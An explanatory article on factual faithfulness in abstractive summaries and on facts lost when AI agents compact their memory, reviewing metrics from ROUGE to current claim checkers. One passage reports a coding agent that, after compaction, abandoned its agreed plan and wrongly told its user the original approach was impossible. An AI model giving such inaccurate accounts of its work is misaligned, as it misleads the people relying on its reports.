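# Factual faithfulness of abstractive summaries and the loss of facts in summarised agent memory

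## What makes a summary faithful, and what is summarised memory?

A summary is factually faithful if its source text supports every claim in it. Language models now write many summaries, including some for their own use. An AI agent, a language model that works through many steps using tools, can produce more text than it can read at once. The usual remedy is to replace the older part of that text with a summary. The agent then works from the summary, so any fact the summary gets wrong or leaves out is also wrong or missing in the agent's memory.

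Most of the vocabulary for such errors comes from research on news summaries.

### Extractive and abstractive summaries

An extractive summary copies sentences from the source. An abstractive summary restates the source in new words, which usually makes it more readable but gives the writer more chances to make mistakes. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes this freedom to reword as both a benefit and a risk.

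Most real summaries fall between the two, and Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how accuracy changes across that range. They scored each summary for abstractiveness, where 0% roughly means copied word for word and 100% means no shared wording. They had the same model summarise the same articles several times, first rewarding copying and then penalising it more and more heavily, and asked people to check whether sentences from the summaries were correct. For a model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, the share of correct sentences fell from 94.8% to 76.7% as abstractiveness rose from 9.7% to 70.8%. For a model trained on another news collection, the share fell from 82.2% to 53.5%. These models were small by current standards, so the rates are out of date, but the kind of mistake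 they made is still instructive. One article reported that a panda cub had made its debut on a Wednesday in a five-minute live stream, and the most heavily reworded summary described a five-minute live-streamed birth instead.

### Faithful and factual

A claim in a summary is faithful if the source supports it, and factual if it is true, regardless of the source. The two often coincide, but not always. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary placed the election in 2016, which is true but unfaithful because the article never mentions the year. Conversely, a summary that accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake is faithful but false.

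Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check summaries of 500 BBC articles. For the best of the four systems, 26.9% of the summaries were faithful. Including those that were unfaithful but true raised the figure to only 34.7%, so when that system went beyond the article, it was usually wrong. Even more of the human-written summaries, 76.9%, contained something that the article did not support, because each was the introductory sentence of a BBC story, which often carries facts that the rest of the story leaves out.

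There was no consensus on whether a summary may add true information. Maynez and colleagues favoured allowing it, which seems reasonable for news. It works much less well for a record of a private conversation, which can be checked only against the conversation itself, so faithfulness to that source is the standard that matters.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Many say "factual consistency" where others say "faithfulness", and Dreyer and colleagues use "factuality" for agreement with the input text, which is the opposite of the usage above.

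### Distortions, additions and omissions

Maynez and colleagues call any unsupported part of a summary a hallucination, and they classify hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source. For example, one system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan"; the article mentions Khan and the office of mayor, but nothing in it indicates that he is a former mayor. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the source, as when another system gave the candidate the wrong name, "Nigel Goldsmith".

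Huang and colleagues restate the distinction in terms of contradiction. In their example, the source reports an earthquake north of the Italian city of Lucca. A summary places the earthquake in central Italy, which they count as intrinsic because it contradicts the source. The summary also gives a death toll of at least seven, which they count as extrinsic because the source neither supports nor contradicts it. The two versions of the distinction agree on most cases, but not all. The London article doesn't rule out that Khan had once been mayor, so his invented past is intrinsic for Maynez and colleagues but would be extrinsic for Huang and colleagues. Counts of the two types from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

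Plainer terms are enough for most purposes. A distorted detail is a fact from the source that the summary states wrongly, like the location of the earthquake. An unsupported claim is one that the source neither states nor implies, like the seven deaths. An omission is a fact in the source that the summary leaves out. Neither version of the scheme covers omissions, because annotators mark words in the summary, and a missing fact has no words there to mark.

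### A worked example

Suppose an agent is helping a small team to move its customer records into a new system. Dana leads the project and Omar knows the old system. Eight facts come up in their conversation with the agent, two of them about a database program called MongoDB and one about a rival program, PostgreSQL. The agent's history is then replaced by this summary:

"The customer records move to a PostgreSQL database on 14 March. Dana vetoed MongoDB. The import program retries a failed import up to 5 times. Dates in the Oslo files have the day before the month. Omar answers questions about the old system. The old system has a full backup."

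| No. | Fact in the conversation | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The move takes place on 14 March. | Correct |
| 2 | The import program retries a failed import at most 7 times. | Distorted (5 times) |
| 3 | Dana vetoed MongoDB. | Correct |
| 4 | The reason for the veto is that the hosting contract does not cover MongoDB. | Omitted |
| 5 | The agent must get Dana's approval before it deletes any record. | Omitted |
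| 6 | The new system uses PostgreSQL. | Correct |
| 7 | The Oslo office's files write the day before the month. | Correct |
| 8 | Omar answers questions about the old system. | Correct |
| – | (Nobody mentioned a backup.) | Unsupported claim |

Each row is an atomic fact, a statement small enough to be true or false as a whole. The summary contains seven such statements: five correct ones, the wrong retry limit and the invented backup. Its score depends on which of two questions we ask.

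Share of claims supported = supported claims in the summary ÷ all claims in the summary = 5 ÷ 7 ≈ 71%

Completeness = source facts stated correctly ÷ all listed source facts = 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5%

The two scores are close in this example only by coincidence. Deleting the retry limit and the backup from the summary would raise the share of supported claims to 5 out of 5 but leave completeness at 5 out of 8. A summary that kept only the date would still be perfectly faithful, with a completeness of 1 out of 8. Maynez and colleagues similarly note that a system can pass automatic checks for support every time by copying the first sentence of the article. Conversely, a long summary that gave all eight facts correctly and added eight inventions would have a completeness of 100%, but half of its claims would be unsupported.

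*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to evaluate summaries, with nearly the same pair of formulas as above, but it measures faithfulness by counting sentences instead of claims. In its example, only one sentence of a three-sentence summary is accurate, so the summary scores 33% for faithfulness. It still scores 75% for completeness because it covers three of the four key facts. The summary of Dana's project has four sentences, two of which contain an error, so its faithfulness score is 50% by sentences instead of 71% by claims.

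Completeness also depends on who draws up the list of facts. Song and colleagues prefer lists written by people, who know what matters in a field such as medicine or sales, and let a language model extract the list when no human-written list exists. Someone who left the Oslo date format off the list as too trivial would not notice if the summary lost it. The formula gives every fact the same weight, so forgetting who answers questions about the old system lowers completeness by one eighth, the same as forgetting that deletions need approval.

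### How to read a metric's results

Checking claims by hand is slow, so researchers use metrics, which are automatic procedures for scoring summaries. Some metrics are language-model judges, which are language models prompted to assess a summary against its source. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in such judges, rates faithfulness and completeness separately. Researchers evaluate a metric by comparing its scores with those people gave to the same summaries.

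Correlation, a number between −1 and 1, is one way to compare a metric's scores with people's. At 1 the two sets of scores agree perfectly, at 0 they show no such relationship, and below 0 the metric tends to give higher scores to summaries that people score lower. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation depends only on their order. Suppose people give four summaries the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The order is identical, so Spearman correlation is 1. Pearson correlation is about 0.90 because the jump from 0.3 to 0.9 means the scores don't follow a straight line.

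Words like "moderate" are a poor guide to these numbers because researchers use different scales. A correlation of 0.45 is "moderate" on the scale that Maynez and colleagues use but only "fair" on the one in *Raiders of the Lost Correlation*, a guide for medical researchers. Song and colleagues report correlations both for single summaries and for the average scores of whole summarising systems, and some metrics that rank systems well are weak on single summaries. The figure for single summaries is the relevant one when deciding whether to trust a particular summary.

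Area under the curve (AUC) suits a yes-or-no question such as whether a summary is faithful. It is the chance that a metric scores a randomly chosen faithful summary above a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect metric gives 1. If two faithful summaries score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unfaithful ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the metric ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, and its AUC is 0.75. The curve plots correct detections against false alarms as the pass mark, the score needed to count as faithful, moves. A high AUC doesn't show where to set that mark. When a metric gives a verdict of right or wrong, researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful items, so that a metric that approves everything doesn't look good just because errors are rare.

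### Agents and their records

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLMs are large language models. The agent reads a request, calls a tool, reads the result, and decides what to do next. All of this has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can read at once, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to working memory. Window size is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The current flagship Claude models hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. An agent can still run out of room, because the files it opens and the output of its tools take up space along with the conversation.

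Compaction replaces an agent's earlier history with something shorter, usually a summary that the model writes itself. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* documents a service that works this way, and OpenAI also offers compaction. Some methods instead cut text by fixed rules. A summarised memory stores an agent's past as summaries instead of the original records.

A source record is an original message, tool result or document as it entered the agent's history. A derived record is a summary, note or extracted fact that a model wrote from source records or from other derived records. Dana's message about seven retries is a source record, and the summary with five retries is a derived record. If the agent compacts its history again the next day, it writes the new summary from the old one, which doesn't contain the number seven. Provenance is a stored link from a derived record back to the records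 it was written from.

### Why an agent depends on single facts

Someone who reads a news summary mostly wants the gist. If the summary puts an earthquake in the wrong part of Italy, the reader will have a false belief but will probably never act on it, and can easily check the original article.

An agent acts on its summary, so with the one above it would set the retry limit to 5. If it later had to clear out old customer records, it would find no rule against deleting them and a mention of a backup that may not exist. A score of 71% or 62.5% doesn't show how serious these errors are. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) opens with a medical example in which an agent reads that a patient is allergic to penicillin, one fact among dozens in the history, and compaction later rewords or omits that line.

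It is also hard to know in advance which facts to keep. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, describe a summary as a prediction about what the session will need later. For example, the date format of the Oslo files is trivial until the agent opens one. They also point out that the agent is unlikely to search for a missing fact unless there is some sign that it is gone.

In the case they studied, a coding agent had settled on a way to do exactly what its user wanted, but its history was compacted before it had built anything. It then produced a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. When the researchers reran the session from the same point without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. This is a single case with a fairly small model, but users of coding agents report similar problems, including agents that revive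 rejected ideas or stop following standing instructions. Woolford and Suzuki doubt that lost facts explain all of these problems. Sometimes the agent still has the fact but has lost the information about how settled it was. For instance, if Fact 4 in the example loses the reason for Dana's veto, the agent still has the fact that she rejected MongoDB, but it can't tell whether the obstacle was contractual or a passing preference.

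Losing a detail from the summary doesn't always cause harm. The agent may never need the detail about Omar, and it can often recover a missing detail from the project's files. Some systems also keep the full conversation outside the context window, where the agent can search it. If a system doesn't keep the original messages, the loss also affects the people who supervise the agent, because they can't apply either formula or confirm that the retry limit was ever 7.

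## Do word-overlap, question-answering and entailment scores track factual accuracy?

Word-overlap, question-answering and entailment scores track factual accuracy only weakly, judging by the studies that compared them with human ratings. They measure shared words, similar meanings, logical support or matching answers rather than accuracy itself, and each of these can differ from accuracy in its own way. The metrics date from 2004 to 2021, before researchers began using large language models as judges, so most of the numbers below are mainly of historical interest, although several of the metrics remain in use.

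Researchers tested these scores mainly on two collections of news articles, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The CNN/DailyMail summaries are bullet points written by editors, and models trained on them copy a lot from the article. XSum contains BBC articles, including the ones Maynez and colleagues used, and treats each article's first sentence as its summary. Models trained on XSum reword much more.

### Shared words: ROUGE

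ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, compares a summary with a reference, which is a summary of the same text written by a person. It counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words:

ROUGE-n = n-grams of the reference that also occur in the summary ÷ all n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The formula gives recall, the share of the reference that the summary covers. Many papers instead report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Precision is the share of the summary's n-grams that occur in the reference.

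Suppose the reference for Dana's project includes the sentence "The program retries a failed import up to 7 times." A summary that changes the 7 to a 5 keeps nine of the ten words, so its ROUGE-1 is 90%. Its ROUGE-2 is 78%, because the change affects two of the nine pairs of adjacent words. In a reference of a hundred words, the wrong digit would lower ROUGE-1 by about one percentage point. "A failed import gets at most seven more attempts" is correct, but its ROUGE-1 is 30% because it shares only three words with the reference.

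Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, point out that adding "not" to "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" reverses its meaning but leaves nearly all the n-grams intact. ROUGE-1 would be 100% by the formula above, since every word of the original remains.

ROUGE also doesn't compare the summary with the source article, so it can't distinguish an invented claim from a correct one that the reference leaves out. If the reference contains a claim that the article doesn't support, as most XSum references do, a summary scores higher for repeating it.

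Dreyer and colleagues made one model copy or reword its source to different degrees, and their results show that ROUGE responds little to accuracy. From the CNN/DailyMail model's most accurate setting to its least accurate, the share of correct sentences fell by 18 percentage points, but ROUGE-L rose slightly, from 37.9 to 39.3.

### Similar meanings: BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact matches with degrees of similarity. BERT, an early language model, first turns every token of the summary and the reference into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on both the word and its context. BERTScore then computes the cosine similarity between each summary token and each reference token, which is highest when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Each token keeps only its best match:

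Precision = average, over the summary's tokens, of the best similarity to any reference token

Recall = average, over the reference's tokens, of the best similarity to any summary token

BERTScore is usually reported as the F1 of its precision and recall. Unlike ROUGE, it gives credit for synonyms. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", some word-overlap metrics score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because it shares more words with the reference. BERTScore can match "imported" with "foreign".

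The same tolerance is a drawback for checking facts. A 5 and a 7 in otherwise identical sentences have similar embeddings, so they match fairly well, and the score averages that match with the perfect matches of the other words. Zhang and colleagues showed that BERTScore agrees well with human ratings of translations and image captions, but did not test it on summaries.

### Logical support: FactCC and SummaC

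A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the statement. This is close to the definition of faithfulness. Entailment classifiers take two texts and give the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They should usually classify a distorted detail as a contradiction and an unsupported claim as neither.

Entailment classifiers trained on pairs of short sentences did badly with whole articles. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, found that BERT trained on standard entailment data had a balanced accuracy of about 52% on real summaries, where guessing gives 50%. They therefore made about a million training examples of their own.

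FactCC is a classifier that takes an article and one summary sentence and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent. A program made its training examples from sentences in CNN/DailyMail articles. For a consistent example, the program left the sentence unchanged or translated it into another language and back, which changes the wording but not the meaning. For an inconsistent one, it swapped a number, name or pronoun for another (a debt of $12.6 million became $3.45 million, for example), or added or removed a "not". FactCC reached 74% balanced accuracy on 503 summary sentences that the researchers had labelled themselves.

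FactCC would have a good chance of catching Dana's wrong retry limit, since its training included number swaps. It is weaker on errors that are hard to write rules for. Kryściński and colleagues reviewed its mistakes and found that most involved violations of common sense, which people spot immediately. It also checks one summary sentence at a time, so it can miss a pronoun that refers to the wrong person in the previous sentence. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) also reports that FactCC fails on highly abstractive summaries.

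Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, went back to ordinary entailment classifiers and argued that the trouble was the length of the input. In their example, a classifier that takes the whole article and the whole summary gives a 0.91 probability of entailment, even though the article doesn't support the summary's third sentence. SummaC instead pairs every article sentence with every summary sentence. For the same example, the probabilities of entailment are:

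| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simple version of SummaC averages the bottom row, which gives 0.67. Without the third sentence, the summary would score 0.985. Because a single outlier can determine a column's maximum, a second version uses the whole column. It counts how many probabilities fall into each of 50 ranges and applies learned weights to the counts.

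Laban and colleagues tested these methods on six collections of summaries with human labels. The second version of SummaC averaged 74.4% balanced accuracy, compared with 62.8% for FactCC. FactCC scored 75.9% on its own test set but only 57.6% on XSum summaries, so what it learned was fairly specific to the kind of text it was trained on. SummaC also scored below its average on the XSum summaries, at 66.4%.

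Splitting the text makes it harder to verify a summary sentence that draws on several source sentences. If Dana vetoes MongoDB in one message and explains in another that the hosting contract doesn't cover it, no single source sentence entails a summary sentence that correctly combines the two. Kryściński and colleagues had rejected sentence-by-sentence checking for this reason. Further tests in *SummaC* suggest that splitting mostly makes up for a weak classifier. With one classifier, splitting both texts raised the simple version's accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With another, trained on more varied data, accuracy was 72.1% with or without splitting.

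### Matching answers: QAGS and QuestEval

If a summary is faithful, a question about it should have the same answer in the source. Wang and colleagues built QAGS on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. A program picks out names and noun phrases from the summary as possible answers.
2. A language model writes questions to which they are the answers, and the 20 most probable questions remain after filtering.
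3. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. The score is the average word overlap, measured by F1, between the two answers.

In one example, a summary of a rugby report says Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" scores 0 because the answer is "Kevin Sinfield" in the summary but "Joel Moon" in the article. A question about who joined the Leeds team also scores 0 because the article doesn't answer it. A third question, about how many matches Leeds won, scores 1 because the answer from both texts is "six matches". The average is about 0.33. Even the third score is doubtful, because the article describes an unbeaten run of six matches, which could include draws.

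A person can read the questions to find out which claim failed, which isn't possible with a single number from ROUGE. But QAGS takes its questions from the summary, so it never asks about a fact that the summary omits. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added a second set of questions taken from the source:

Precision = average overlap of answers, over the questions from the summary

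Recall = sum of (weight × probability that the summary answers the question) ÷ sum of weights, over the questions from the source

The weights come from a model that predicts whether a human-written summary would answer the question. The QuestEval score is the F1 of precision and recall. In Dana's case, a source question about who must approve deletions would lower recall, because the summary doesn't answer it. A source question about the number of retries would count as answered even though the answer is wrong, so the error would lower only precision.

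Precision compares words, so "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" don't match at all, although they name the same organisation. Running the extra models is also slow. In Laban and colleagues' speed test, QuestEval processed about 23 articles a minute and SummaC about 430.

### Comparisons with human judgement

To test QAGS, Wang and colleagues had three people judge whether each summary sentence was consistent with the article, for 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries and 239 XSum summaries. A summary's score was the share of its sentences that the majority judged consistent. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021) later ran several metrics on the same summaries in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*.

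Xie and colleagues also used the 1,200 abstractive summaries from a third collection, SummEval, which Fabbri and Kryściński (2020) created to re-evaluate 14 metrics. The full collection has 1,600 summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, generated by 16 systems. Three experts rated each summary for consistency with the article and for coherence, fluency and relevance.

The table gives Pearson correlations with the human judgements of consistency. In the rows marked "source", the metric compares the summary with sentences from the article instead of with a reference.

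| Metric | CNN/DailyMail, 2020 test | CNN/DailyMail, 2021 re-run | XSum, 2020 test | XSum, 2021 re-run | SummEval, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-1, source | – | 0.44 | – | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| BERTScore | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| BERTScore, source | – | 0.48 | – | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| QAGS | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| QuestEval | – | 0.49 | – | 0.07 | 0.37 |

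When its inventors tested QAGS on CNN/DailyMail, its correlation with human scores was 0.55, well ahead of the other metrics, but that accounts for only about 30% of the variation in those scores. In the re-run it fell to 0.31, barely above ROUGE-1. QuestEval also did worse when others tested it. Scialom and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.29 on the XSum summaries, and Xie and colleagues reported 0.07. ROUGE-1, which only counts matching words, had the same correlation both times. Metrics that chain several models together are apparently hard to reproduce, so a correlation from the paper that introduces one deserves some suspicion.

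Comparing summaries with the source instead of a reference mattered about as much as changing the metric. On CNN/DailyMail, plain word overlap with the source did better than QAGS in the re-run. References are a poor substitute for the source partly because an article can be summarised well in many ways and most datasets include only one. Scialom and colleagues found that on SummEval, cutting the number of references per article from 11 to one lowered ROUGE-1's correlation with consistency from 0.18 to 0.11 and BERTScore's from 0.20 to 0.09.

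Their results also show that a broader score can be a worse check of accuracy. QuestEval's precision alone correlated at 0.47 with consistency on SummEval, and adding weighted recall lowered the correlation to 0.42. Recall did help with relevance, the experts' rating of whether a summary had picked the important content.

### Controlling for the dataset and the system

A metric can correlate with human scores even if it cannot tell an accurate summary from an inaccurate one. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) collected judgements of 2,250 summaries from nine systems, five trained on CNN/DailyMail and four on XSum. Three people checked every sentence. At least one error appeared in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. Any metric that gives XSum summaries lower scores will therefore correlate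 with human scores on the combined data.

The dataset and the system that wrote the summary are both confounders here, meaning that they affect both sets of scores and make them appear related. To remove their influence, Pagnoni and colleagues computed partial correlations. In effect, they grouped the summaries by each combination of dataset and system, subtracted the group's average from the human scores and from the metric's scores, and correlated what was left.

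For example, suppose people give two CNN/DailyMail summaries 0.8 and 1.0 and two XSum summaries 0 and 0.2, while a metric gives them 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The ordinary Pearson correlation is 0.84, which looks excellent. But within each pair, the metric gives the higher score to the summary that people rated lower. Subtracting each dataset's average leaves human scores of −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1 and metric scores of 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, which have a correlation of −1.

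With this control, every metric in FRANK had a low Pearson correlation:

| Metric | All summaries | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| QAGS | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| BERTScore precision, source | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

FactCC, which Kryściński and colleagues designed to find factual errors, did only slightly better than ROUGE-1 overall. The control can't explain why QAGS dropped from 0.55 to 0.13 on CNN/DailyMail, because the original 235 summaries all came from a single system. FRANK covered more systems and used 10 questions per summary instead of 20. The number of questions probably matters, since Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.41 with 10 questions.

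The metrics also responded to different errors. FactCC was the best at finding wrong names, relations and circumstances, but it was nearly useless for errors in how sentences connect, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to. Most of BERTScore's correlation came from claims that the article didn't contain. On CNN/DailyMail, FactCC and QAGS did better on summaries from older systems than on those from newer, pretrained models, which made fewer errors. Pagnoni and colleagues infer that the artificial errors used to train FactCC resemble the older systems' mistakes. If so, a checker trained this way becomes less useful as summarisers improve.

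Huang and colleagues describe a separate comparison in which the best correlation on XSum was no higher than 0.5. It came from embedding similarity, and only after a search for the best-performing language model layer. People also disagree about some summaries, which limits how high any of these correlations could go.

### Why XSum is harder, and what copying does

Nearly every metric does worse on XSum. One reason is that its summaries reword the article more, so fewer words match and a correct claim can look as different from the article as a wrong one. Another is that XSum uses each article's first sentence as the summary, and that sentence often includes information missing from the rest of the article, so models trained on XSum learn to add details that aren't in the article. Wang and colleagues had to put the first sentence back into the article before people or QAGS could judge the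 summaries sensibly. XSum summaries are also only one sentence long, so the majority vote scores each one either 0 or 1, whereas a three-sentence summary can score in between.

A summary sentence copied from the source is usually accurate, and it also has high word overlap with the source, nearly identical embeddings and obvious entailment. This helps explain why comparing summaries with the source works so well on CNN/DailyMail, but it also means a metric can do well there by detecting copying.

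Dreyer and colleagues compared FactCC scores with human judgements for systems trained on CNN/DailyMail. People judged 92.5% of the sentences correct for a system that copied almost everything and 91.2% for BART, a pretrained model that reworded somewhat more. The FactCC scores were 90.7% and 75.9%, a gap of about 15 points instead of about one. Copying doesn't fully explain the difference, because a third system reworded slightly more than BART and was less accurate according to people, at 81.5%, yet had a higher FactCC score than BART, at 86.8%.

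Accuracy rates from different systems are hard to compare for the same reason. Without any constraint on copying, 91.2% of sentences from Dreyer and colleagues' CNN/DailyMail model were correct, compared with 45.3% from their XSum model, but the XSum model's abstractiveness was 80.8% and the CNN/DailyMail model's only 17.6%. The researchers fitted a line through each model's results at several settings and estimated that, at 50% abstractiveness, accuracy would be 84.4% for the CNN/DailyMail model and 56.7% for the XSum model. Rewording therefore accounts for part of the difference, and much of the rest probably comes from the training data.

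They also proposed a combined score:

Adjusted accuracy = (2 × accuracy + abstractiveness) ÷ 3

The score for the CNN/DailyMail model rises from 66.7 at its normal setting to 74.7 when the model rewords most heavily, although accuracy falls from 91.2% to 76.7%. That may be a fair trade for a news site that wants fresh prose, but the score would be a bad way to choose a summariser for an agent's memory, where new wording has no value in itself.

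### Which of these are still in use

Researchers still use several of these metrics. *QFS-Composer* (2026), which describes a summarisation system for languages with little training data, uses QAGS and QuestEval for evaluation. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) uses BERTScore to assess generated text about air quality and describes the metric as highly correlated with human judgement. That is true for the translations Zhang and colleagues tested it on, but the correlations above are a better guide to factual accuracy in summaries.

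Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, used SummEval to test a small current embedding model. The model produces one embedding for a whole text instead of one per token, and the score is the similarity between the article's embedding and the summary's. The score's Spearman correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.21 for consistency and 0.41 for relevance, so it tracked a summary's coverage of the right material better than its accuracy. In a separate test, the model nearly always scored a close copy with one altered fact higher than a faithful rewrite. After Adeola retrained the model to respond more to facts and less to wording, the correlation with consistency on SummEval fell to 0.02, probably because the retrained model also gives a lower score for missing facts, and every summary leaves some out.

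## Do trained checkers and language-model judges do better?

Trained checkers and language-model judges detect unsupported claims better than the older metrics, especially in heavily reworded summaries. The best still get about a fifth of cases wrong, and some respond to wording as well as facts. They also check only the claims a summary contains, so they mostly miss omissions.

### Trained checkers: AlignScore and MiniCheck

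AlignScore (2023) and MiniCheck (2024) are small language models that do one job, which is to estimate whether a text supports a claim. AlignScore learned this from the data of seven tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase detection. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how it scores a summary:

1. It splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the summary into sentences.
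2. For each sentence and each chunk, it estimates the probability that the chunk supports the sentence.
3. It keeps the highest probability for each sentence.
4. It averages those probabilities over the summary.

SummaC's simple version works the same way but compares single sentences, so it can reject a correct claim whose evidence is spread over several sentences. A 350-token chunk can contain both Dana's veto and the reason for it, so it can support a summary sentence that combines them.

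Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) argued in *MiniCheck* that checkers still did badly when a claim contained several facts or needed evidence from several sentences, so they built training examples of such claims. GPT-3.5 split a claim into atomic facts, and GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. For the retry limit, the pair might be "Failed imports follow the same rule as failed downloads" and "The program retries a failed download up to 7 times." GPT-4 then wrote one document that included every sentence and so supports the claim, and others that each left out one sentence and so usually don't support it. A second method started from real documents and removed their sentences one at a time.

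The researchers combined the resulting 14,000 examples with 21,000 from an existing entailment collection. Three of the researchers checked a sample of the new examples by hand and found that about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Adding the new examples still raised the main MiniCheck version's score from 59.9% to 74.7% on the benchmark described below.

MiniCheck takes a whole summary sentence at a time and counts it as supported if its score against some source document is above 0.5.

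### Prompted judges

A prompted judge needs no special training, only instructions that define an error and ask for a verdict or a score. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, told their judge to use only the supplied evidence and to reject a claim if any important part of it was missing from the evidence, contradicted, exaggerated or wrong about a number or date. Such prompt details matter. Before publication, they discovered that the instructions for only one of the two models they compared listed wrong names as errors, so they corrected the other prompt and repeated the runs.

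In 2026 several companies released decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers and give a probability for each instead of writing text. They cost far less to run. Do Rosario and Atef estimate that checking a thousand claims costs about 5 cents with the decision model Jev and $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

### Results on LLM-AggreFact

Tang and colleagues also assembled LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a source. It originally combined ten datasets and now has eleven. Four of them consist of summaries. Two of these use CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles, and the other two use transcripts of interviews and city council meetings. Most of the remaining datasets contain answers to questions or sentences from Wikipedia. A checker's overall score is its balanced accuracy averaged across the datasets.

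In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report that the best single model on the leaderboard in mid-November 2026 was nimble-v4-max, a decision model from Bespoke Labs, which scored 79.45%. Cloudflare's Clef scored 79.0%, and Perplexity's Decider v1.2 and TypeSafe's Jev 1.13.0 both scored 78.7%. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which they sell, combines two decision models with a general-purpose model and scored 79.51%. They describe the result as a tie because their margin of error is about one point either way.

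The table compares the balanced accuracy, in per cent, of old and new checkers on the ten original datasets. It uses the scores for each dataset from Tang and colleagues for 2024, *HalluGuard* (2025) for 2025, and Hobbs and Hinson for 2026.

| Checker | Year of test | Ten datasets | Four summary datasets | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simple version | 2024 | 67.9 | 63.3 | 51.1 | 61.5 |
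| AlignScore | 2024 | 70.4 | 66.4 | 52.4 | 71.4 |
| MiniCheck, main version | 2024 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 69.9 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 75.3 | 73.6 | 66.7 | 76.5 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 2025 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 76.7 | 74.9 | 69.1 | 76.3 |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 78.4 | 75.5 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 78.7 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 75.0 |

Automatic scores now track factual accuracy on XSum better than they used to. The older metrics had correlations near zero there, and SummaC's accuracy is 61.5%, but several newer checkers reach 76% to 79%. On the meeting summaries, accuracy similarly rises from 71.0% for SummaC to 82.4% for nimble-v4-max.

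But progress on summaries has been slow since 2024. The average score on the four summary datasets has risen by less than three points, and on CNN/DailyMail nimble-v4-max does worse than the much smaller MiniCheck did two years earlier. Disputed human labels may partly explain this. The test labels are also public, so some models may have seen them in training.

CNN/DailyMail is difficult partly because each summary has several sentences, often with a single wrong detail. GauntletScore checks the sentences separately, which seems to be the main reason for its lead. Hobbs and Hinson looked at 15 summaries that their system judged correctly but one of its component models, used alone, did not. In eight, the system did better because it isolated one sentence. Even so, it caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries.

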